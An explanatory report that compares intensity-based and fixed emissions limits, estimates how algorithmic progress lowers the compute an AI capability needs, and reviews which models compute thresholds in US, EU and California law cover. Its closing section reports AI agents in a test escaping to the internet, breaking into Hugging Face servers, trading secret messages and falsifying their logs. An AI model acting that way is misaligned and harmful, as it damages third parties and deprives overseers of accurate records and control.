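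### What happened in real countries

GDP and emissions both rise over time in most developing countries, so the raw figures usually correlate well. But the condition requires the forecast errors to correlate, and the raw correlation is weak evidence of that. Since forecasts of the two have tended to be off by similar percentages, Marschinski and Edenhofer suggest 0.5 as a rule of thumb for the minimum correlation. They report that Newell and Pizer's estimates for 19 high-emitting countries ranged from 0.01 to 0.74. A low value is plausible where farming is a large part of the economy or where, as in France, most electricity is nuclear. A run of cold winters can also raise emissions without any change in GDP.

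Marschinski and Edenhofer illustrate the danger by supposing that in 2000 China, India and Russia had each promised to keep their 2010 emissions at the level the US Energy Information Administration had forecast in 1999. They then compare that forecast with the one the agency made in 2009.

| Country | 1999 forecast of GDP | 1999 forecast of emissions | Result under a fixed cap | Result under an intensity target |
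|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 percent too low | 29 percent too low | must cut 2,122 million tons | surplus of 62 million tons |
| India | 21 percent too low | 4 percent too high | surplus of 49 million tons | surplus of 433 million tons |
| Russia | 42 percent too low | 10 percent too low | must cut 187 million tons | surplus of 1,000 million tons |

Under a fixed cap, a promise meant to require no cuts would have forced China to cut emissions by 29 percent. An intensity target would have removed nearly all of that cut. In India and Russia, GDP exceeded its forecast by far more than emissions did, so an intensity target would have given both countries huge surplus allowances. They could have sold these through international emissions trading without cutting anything. Negotiators call such allowances "hot air". Three countries and one forecast are too few to establish how often this happens,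 but they show that an index can make the outcome worse when GDP misses its forecast by much more than emissions do.

Jotzo and Pezzey are more favorable to indexing. Using data for 1971 to 2000, they found that emissions' departures from trend moved significantly with GDP's in 23 of the 30 largest emitters. GDP forecasts also had smaller errors than emissions forecasts, which lowers the minimum correlation needed for an indexed limit to beat a fixed one. But the link with GDP held only for emissions from burning fossil fuels, not for methane, nitrous oxide or carbon dioxide from clearing forests.

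Their rule therefore sets the best degree of indexing by dividing the share of a country's emissions that moves with GDP by its target as a share of forecast emissions. In their model of a worldwide treaty for 2020, Japan's share is 0.97 and its target is 72 percent of forecast emissions, so its index is 1.34. If Japan's GDP came out 1 percent higher than expected, its allowance should rise by 1.34 percent. For Indonesia, where most emissions came from deforestation, the index is 0.19. An ordinary intensity target, which has an index of 1, did worse than a fixed cap in four of the 18 regions: Brazil, Indonesia, Southeast Asia and a group of mostly poor countries.

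In Jotzo and Pezzey's model, ordinary intensity targets led to worldwide emissions cuts 10 percent larger than under fixed caps, and tailored ones to cuts 17 percent larger. These increases depend on the assumption that governments fear losses and accept stricter targets when costs are more predictable. Jotzo and Pezzey set that fear strong enough to reduce cuts under fixed caps by a third. If governments don't mind risk, the extra cuts disappear, though indexing still saves money. The results also depend on how closely emissions follow GDP. When Jotzo and Pezzey assumed that only half of energy emissions did so, ordinary intensity targets led to cuts 15 percent smaller than under fixed caps, while tailored ones still led to cuts 7 percent larger.

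Tailoring the index to each country looks hard in practice. Each country would have to negotiate an index as well as a target, and would have a reason to ask for an index that suited it. GDP figures also come out late, so a country would learn its exact allowance only after the period had ended.

Marschinski and Edenhofer prefer a fixed cap, partly because a country can also protect itself against unexpected emissions by buying allowances from abroad, or by saving and borrowing them over time. In a simple two-period model, a country whose emissions come out 10 tons higher than expected borrows 5 tons from its next allowance. If the surprises in the two periods are unrelated, this halves the first-period fluctuation in required cuts and raises it by 12 percent in the second period, when the country repays the allowances. For an intensity target to halve the fluctuation, the correlation between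 emissions and GDP would have to be at least 0.87. A government that has built up a large debt of allowances may default on it, so regulators usually restrict borrowing.

### A charge on emissions and a subsidy to output

Most of this analysis treats a country as a single emitter that chooses how much to cut. Companies also choose how much to produce, and a limit per unit of output affects how much they make. Such limits are common. *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control* gives the example of new American power plants, which could emit no more than 520 nanograms of sulfur dioxide per joule of fuel. The economist Gloria Helfand compared several kinds of standard in 1991 and found that a limit per unit of output could "lead to the perverse result that pollution increases".

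Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) worked out the mechanism for low-carbon fuel standards, which California was then introducing. The standard limits the average carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy in the fuel that companies sell. For each fuel, a company that complies at least cost sells up to the point where

price = marginal cost + λ × (b − s)

where b is the fuel's emissions per unit of energy, s is the standard, and λ is the value to the company of being allowed to emit one more kilogram. Multiplied out, the last term is a charge of λb on emissions and a subsidy of λs on every unit of energy sold.

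Suppose, with made-up numbers, that gasoline emits 100 kilograms per unit of energy, ethanol emits 70, the standard is 90 and λ is 20 cents per kilogram. Gasoline bears a $20 charge and gets an $18 subsidy, for an effective tax of $2. Ethanol bears a $14 charge and gets the same $18, for an effective subsidy of $4, even though burning it releases carbon dioxide. A carbon tax at the same rate would charge $20 and $14.

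The subsidy can raise total emissions. Say the companies start by selling 9 units of gasoline and 1 of ethanol, which emit 970 kilograms, an average of 97 per unit. They could meet the standard by selling 6 units of gasoline and 3 of ethanol, cutting emissions to 810, or by selling 8 units of gasoline and 4 of ethanol, raising them to 1,080. The average is 90 in both cases. The second outcome would require ethanol that is cheap to expand and drivers who buy more fuel when its price falls.

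Holland and colleagues calibrated their model to American gasoline and ethanol and found that a carbon-intensity standard was unlikely to raise emissions. A standard that cut carbon intensity by 10 percent lowered emissions, in one case by as much as 45 percent, but it cost between $307 and $2,272 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. A rule that measured companies' emissions against their past energy output achieved the same reduction for $60 to $868 a ton. Companies can't raise their past output by selling more now, so this rule doesn't subsidize extra sales and works like an ordinary system of tradable emissions permits.

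The standard costs more because it rewards only some ways of cutting emissions. Carpooling and driving less reduce emissions but do nothing to bring the average down. A fuel tax would encourage both. In the example above, a tax of $18 per unit of energy would exactly cancel the subsidy and leave the same $20 and $14 as a carbon tax. Holland and colleagues show that combining the standard with a fuel tax can reach the efficient outcome in general, but no proposal at the time included a fuel tax.

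It is less clear that the subsidy matters for a country's intensity target. Jotzo and Pezzey argue that it doesn't, because governments would not normally cut national output to meet a climate target. Marschinski and Edenhofer find a version of the subsidy in international permit trading. Suppose a country's target allows one ton of carbon dioxide per $2,000 of GDP, and cutting its last ton costs $100. If it buys a permit for a ton instead, it saves $100, its GDP is $100 higher, and its allowance grows by a twentieth of a ton. The country would pay up to about $105 for the permit, and world emissions would rise by about a twentieth of a ton for each ton it bought. At these prices the effect is small, much smaller than for a fuel standard. China's carbon market, which allocates allowances by output, is closer to the fuel standard.

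Marschinski and Edenhofer also question the claim that intensity targets do more than fixed caps to encourage clean energy. A country with little carbon in its energy has smaller swings in emissions, which always makes its burden more predictable under a fixed cap. Under an intensity target, the allowance still swings with GDP, so part of this benefit is lost. In their model, a risk-averse government invests more in lowering carbon intensity under the fixed cap.

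### Trends and shocks

Planners do not need an index to account for growth they can foresee. Suppose a government expects GDP to grow by 3 percent a year and wants emissions to fall by 2 percent a year. It can publish a cap that falls by 2 percent a year or an intensity target that falls by 4.85 percent a year, and if growth is 3 percent, the two allow the same emissions. Ellerman and Sue Wing point out more generally that a series of either kind of limit can follow any emissions path. For example, a country whose emissions must rise for a while can set a cap that rises and later falls.

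If growth turns out to be 4 percent instead of 3, the intensity target allows 94.9 percent of the starting level after five years, while the cap still allows 90.4 percent. The difference comes from the extra percentage point of growth each year, compounded, since the schedule already included the expected 3 percent.

A shock in this sense can last for decades. Ellerman and Sue Wing are more concerned with a change in the growth trend itself, such as Japan's slowdown between the 1980s and the 1990s, than with booms and recessions around a steady trend. A schedule set in Japan in 1988 would have assumed growth that never came. Governments may also choose forecasts that suit them. Marschinski and Edenhofer warn that leaders with an intensity target could cling to an optimistic GDP forecast, which promises a generous allowance, to justify doing little.

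Under a 2023 revision of the law, the cap in the EU's carbon market falls each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed baseline from 2024 to 2027, and by 4.4 percent from 2028. Because the baseline doesn't change, the cap falls by the same number of tons each year within each period, apart from occasional one-off adjustments. Legislators chose the rates so that emissions in the sectors covered would be 62 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. The formula doesn't depend on GDP, and companies can work out years ahead how many allowances there should be.

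Factories produced and emitted less in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, but the EU's schedule of emissions allowances did not adjust. By 2013 companies held about 2 billion unused allowances, more than a year's worth of emissions, and the price had fallen from nearly €30 a ton to below €5. The price falls to zero in Ellerman and Sue Wing's simulation of slow growth, but here it stayed above zero because companies could save allowances for later. An intensity limit would have reduced the supply of allowances as output fell.

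European legislators did add an index, but they tied it to the number of unused allowances instead of GDP. Since 2019, whenever that number exceeds a set level, a reserve has taken in allowances that governments would otherwise auction. The reserve must release some if the number drops below a lower level. The count comes from the market's own registry, so the index needs no economic statistics. It also responds to any cause of a surplus, including mild winters and cheap wind power, whereas GDP reflects only the part that comes from the economy. One drawback is that if companies cut emissions faster than expected because clean technology has become cheaper, the reserve withdraws allowances just as it would in a recession.

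## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency from models that developers have already trained, because no registry tracks it the way the EU's tracks unused emissions allowances. Their results differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold improvement a year. The compute needed for a given capability halves every seven and a half months at the low end of that range and every two months at the high end.

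### Where the savings come from

A language model goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. The compute for pretraining is easy to approximate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × tokens of training text

(Tokens are words or pieces of words.)

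The largest known saving came from a new architecture, the basic design of the network. Older designs such as the LSTM read a passage one word at a time, while the Transformer compares all the words with each other at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the Transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. A later design, the mixture of experts, uses only some of a model's parameters on each token. Drawing on other researchers' results, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it was worth about a twofold increase.

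Developers also learned to split compute better between parameters and training text. By the formula above, a model half the size can be trained on twice as much text for the same compute. A rule from 2020 favored bigger models, but research in 2022 showed that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow together. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction alone cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

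Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute is saved by better optimizers, the procedures that decide how far to adjust each parameter during training, and by other improved components. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer and compared the compute it needed to reach the same loss. No single component saved as much as half the compute. The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

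Better data may matter more than any of these components. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 to train small models, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text that most improves a model.

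Patel and Han warn that data selection may help large models less, since they can train on a lot of poor text without harm and strict filtering leaves too little training text. They also think FLOP savings understate the value of work on recipes, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reinforcement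 learning also takes compute, so the saving is smaller if that compute is counted.

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but its own training total leaves that compute out. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP and the student 10²⁴, the student looks a hundred times more efficient. Distillation can therefore bring a capability below a compute threshold soon after a leading developer achieves that capability, but only because the leader has already trained a teacher.

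### Measuring the least compute at each date

The basic method is to fix a level of performance, find the least compute that any model needed to reach it at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls:

halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(compute at the start ÷ compute at the end)

If the minimum compute a capability needs falls from 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in two years, it has halved twice, so the halving time is 12 months.

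Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, in the study that estimated the 25-fold saving for 2012 to 2018. They retrained public models until each matched AlexNet, and found that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 to 16 months. The models are directly comparable because each has to pass the same test, but the study covers a single task and a level of performance that the field had long since surpassed.

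Language models seldom reach exactly the same loss, so Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023 and tested on Wikipedia articles and an older standard collection of text. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters (N) and more training text (D), then let both become more valuable over time:

loss = A ÷ (N × eⁿʸ)^α + B ÷ (D × eᵈʸ)^β

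Here y is the number of years since a base year, and the other letters are estimated from data. The important ones are n and d, the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the halving time in years is ln 2 ÷ (n + d).

Researchers estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that a similar calculation for image recognition gave 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25.

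At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. They point out that no gain in their data is even half that large. Models also got bigger as methods improved, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique, according to which correcting for this could shrink the estimate about tenfold.

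### Gains that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the missing 22,000-fold gain by experiment. In small runs they could account for less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixtures of experts. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, as does the saving from balancing parameters and text. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they reach about 3,360-fold, with those two changes making up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. That is 2.1-fold a year, which halves the compute needed about every 11 months. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer they trained for it had 29 million parameters.

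The measured rate also depends on the baseline. If a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

For the compute threshold in the US executive order of October 2023, the relevant rate of algorithmic progress is the rate since then. The average over 2012–2023 is only a rough guide to it. The two largest gains of the previous decade came from adopting the Transformer and learning how to balance parameters and training text, and developers had already made both by the time of the order, so they couldn't happen again.

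The best evidence on that period is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimates how compute affected their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, separately from release date and developer. Ten times more compute multiplied a model's odds of a right answer by about 2.2. At equal compute, the odds roughly doubled between the first and last of three release periods, an improvement that would have taken 7.5 times more compute in the first period. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, which implies that the compute needed for a given score halved about every seven months. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the improvement was equivalent to 11 times more compute, a halving time of under six months.

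The minimum compute used to reach a fixed score fell much faster. Among ten major developers, it dropped 50-fold in about two years for a score of 15 percent (on a scale where random guessing gets zero), and when Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it dropped nearly 8,000-fold. These figures mix shared progress with company-specific tricks, which Mertens and colleagues say include good datasets and teacher models. They also use the pretraining formula above, which leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute that went into any teacher. So although the 8,000-fold figure is a good measure of how small a capable model can be, it is a poor measure of the total compute needed to produce one from scratch.

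| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 15–16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss, extrapolated to historical budgets | 2012–2023 | about 11 months |
| Patel and Han | scores on easy tests, runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | about 13 months |
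| Mertens and colleagues | score on MMLU-Pro, all developers | 2023 to early 2025 | about 7 months |

(For Patel and Han, the halving time comes from multiplying the savings from data and recipes, which they found to be mostly independent.)

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a faster estimate for recent models of about sixfold a year, which would halve the compute needed in under five months. Some of the spread between estimates may come from how developers measure their own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. But if it ran the new methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old ones might match the result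 with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep this overstatement small. It is larger in comparisons across a decade. A regulator who wants to know how capable a small run can be needs the gain measured at the smaller scale, which is 2.5-fold in this example.

### Prices for using a model

The price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen much faster than the compute needed to train one, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Prices depend on chip costs, competition and how a developer chooses to train, as well as on algorithmic efficiency, though reports on AI often quote such figures as if they measured efficiency alone. For example, a developer can use more compute to train a smaller model on more text, which makes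 each answer cheaper. By one estimate, using 10 to 100 times more training compute produces a model that takes about a tenth as much compute to run. The price of a capability can therefore fall tenfold while the compute used to train it rises.

An essay from February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three rates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The rates agree less than they appear to, because the first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, the second is a guess by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and the third is derived from the falling price of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

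### OpenAI's loss figures

Developers know far more about their own efficiency than outsiders do, and they rarely publish it. But in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss, for which lower is better, was measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99, GPT-4 scored 0.91 and an unnamed later model scored about 0.76, according to Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026).

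Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

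The figures show that effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining rose quickly in 2026, but not how much of the rise came from algorithmic efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, fixed the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and idle computing capacity at once. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and efficiency may have improved at a fairly ordinary pace throughout.

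Even the rise in effective compute is hard to work out from loss. In a simple scaling law,

rise in effective compute = (reducible loss before ÷ reducible loss after)^(1/k)

where reducible loss is the part that more training can remove, and k is between about 0.09 and 0.15 in the studies that Gundlach and colleagues discuss. For the drop from 0.91 to 0.76, if all of the loss is reducible and k is 0.15, effective compute rose a little over threefold. If 0.5 of the loss is irreducible and k is 0.1, it rose about 95-fold. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which is closer.

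The measurements may not be fully comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss per token, and that the company admits its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

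Loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress of those years came from post-training. A regulator who judged efficiency by loss would have seen hardly any of that progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

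In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress in capability isn't reflected in pretraining loss. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open models overall (interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov is unsure of, about half of recent progress doesn't show up in pretraining loss.

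### What a fixed threshold shrinks to

With a halving time, anyone can work out how far a fixed threshold has eroded:

equivalent threshold = original threshold × 2^(−months ÷ halving time)

The equivalent threshold is the compute that today's methods need to match the performance the original threshold gave with the methods available when it was set. The US executive order of October 2023 set its main threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the 38 months to December 2026 contain 4.75 halvings, so the equivalent threshold is about 1/27 of the original.

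| Halving time | Equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 | Cost of a run that size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 × 10²³ | $0.4 million |
| 8 months | 4 × 10²⁴ | $2.6 million |
| 14 months | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | $11 million |

(The costs use Heim and Koessler's figure of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, which is optimistic, and ignore any fall in the price of chips since 2024.)

The results differ by a factor of about 30 because a small difference in the halving time compounds. With a halving time of five or eight months, a model equivalent to one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

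The formula assumes that the halving time stays constant. Ho and colleagues' estimate is an average over more than a decade, and they say their method can't measure progress over short periods. The formula also assumes that new methods save as much in small runs as in large ones. The equivalent threshold applies to a smaller training run, and the evidence on scale suggests that the savings are smaller there too. This should matter little when lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but a great deal when lowering it to 10²⁰.

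Another assumption is that every developer has the average developer's methods. Mertens and colleagues found that some major developers got up to about 60 times more out of their compute than small developers did. Even among models from the same company and period, the most efficient tenth were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth. The equivalent threshold could therefore be far lower for an efficient laboratory than for an average one, and an inefficient team with 10²⁵ FLOP could fall short of what an efficient one did in 2023.

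A halving time based on pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning and distillation. Both have improved a great deal since 2023, which lowers the compute a capability needs by more than the halving time implies. Scale-dependence has the opposite effect. Eight months is still a sensible middle value, mainly because it is close to Mertens and colleagues' estimate for 2023 to early 2025, which uses test scores instead of loss. None of these estimates covers 2026.

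### More developers reach a level while the leaders pass it

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level on the same budget, so those with the largest budgets reach levels that nobody has reached before.

Both effects follow from the same gain in efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer who used 10²⁴ FLOP in both October 2023 and December 2026 would get as much capability from the later run as 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have given in 2023. The leaders get the same 27-fold gain and also use more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. That is about 160-fold over 38 months, so the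 smaller developer would reach the leaders' old level but fall much further behind their new one.

How long a follower takes to catch up with a leader's earlier model depends on the difference in compute:

delay = halving time × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once the compute required has halved 6.6 times, which takes about four and a half years if each halving takes eight months. Distillation can make the delay much shorter, and the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found took about two years. During the delay, a regulator who has tested the leader's model knows roughly what smaller developers will be able to build next.

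Mertens and colleagues' results fit the idea of separate performance and access effects. They find that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while better methods account for much of the improvement in small models. If many gains from better methods require large amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the performance effect is stronger than a uniform halving time implies and the access effect is weaker. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs partly because they focused their research on those runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers would turn to getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

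A fixed threshold continues to cover the leading developers as their training runs grow, unless methods improve so fast that they no longer need the compute. It misses developers who benefit from the access effect, even though their models would have counted as frontier models a few years before. Lowering the threshold would cover them again, but *The Closing Window* warns that this works only while training needs a cluster large enough for someone to notice. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, regulating by compute would probably become infeasible.

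That point is years away on all the usual estimates. One A100 chip performs about 10²² FLOP in a year at full speed. The equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 falls to that level in 2029 if the halving time is five months, in 2032 if it is eight months, and in 2039 if it is fourteen. These dates are probably too early, because the formula is least reliable for very small runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods yields a total gain of only about 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, and Ho and colleagues find no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones by using every modern method.

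## Which models the legal thresholds have caught and missed

Lawmakers have set compute thresholds at two levels, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers date from 2023, when the largest publicly known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government | revoked January 2025 |
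| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents | duties since August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state risk assessments | in force since January 2026 |
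| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | enacted, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois | framework similar to California's | transparency, safety framework, incident reports | enacted |

The executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP probably never covered a released model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a dataset from the research group Epoch AI in which the largest model of 2023 is Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest of 2024 is OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵. Two public models had passed 10²⁶ by April 2025, but President Trump had already revoked the order by then. The order also required companies to report planned training runs, so it may have given officials some early notice. The Biden administration used 10²⁶ again in its January 2025 rules on exporting chips and models,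 which the Trump administration also dropped.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a presumption. A developer whose model passes it must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a serious risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Any developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the text of the act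 posted by the law firm Sidley. In response to opponents, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Brookings, a think tank, says the law applies to only a handful of companies.

New York and Illinois followed California with their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, credits the California law with inspiring the other two. The laws differ in details such as incident-reporting deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's flat 72 hours with California's deadlines, which vary with the severity of the incident.

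### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling work, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report on the statement, these included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less than that amount. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, and that many recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms.

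McCandlish clarified that his figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. SB 53 also counts a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so his figure is close to what the law measures.

SB 53 still covers Anthropic if even one of its models was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and one probably was. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" allows for the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, to have exceeded that threshold. He guesses that several earlier Opus models fell below it. Some of the act's duties apply to the company, but others apply only to its frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. So Anthropic can be a frontier developer under California law even if most of the models it sells are not frontier models.

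California had no good way to find this out. Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and SB 53 doesn't require them to tell the state about a model below the threshold. McCandlish acknowledges that publishing the figure puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

Outside estimates are poor substitutes. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the statement, he worked out what a figure four times lower would imply and settled on about half as many chips, running at a higher numerical precision. Estimating compute from the number of chips requires guessing that precision. By his figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations a second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so a wrong guess can put the estimate on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

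Anthropic doesn't seem to have stayed just below 10²⁶ to avoid the law's requirements, although Brookings reports a worry that companies will do this because the requirements start abruptly at that threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. Falling below 10²⁶ in this case looks like the ordinary progress that Heim and Koessler distinguish from evasion.

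The statement also matters for proposed international agreements, many of which depend on monitoring the computing clusters large enough to train dangerous models. BackslashN thinks it is really bad news for these agreements, since trailing developers with unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Nesov is less alarmed, guessing that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods cut the compute needed to a third, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. They disagree mainly about how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and the Claude models that fell below the threshold may not have those capabilities.

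### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without supervision) exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, that 700 joined the attack, and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, although SB 53 did not require it to.

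McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, but he appears to have meant a threshold of seriousness, not compute. A spokesperson for his office said that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

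The act counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior

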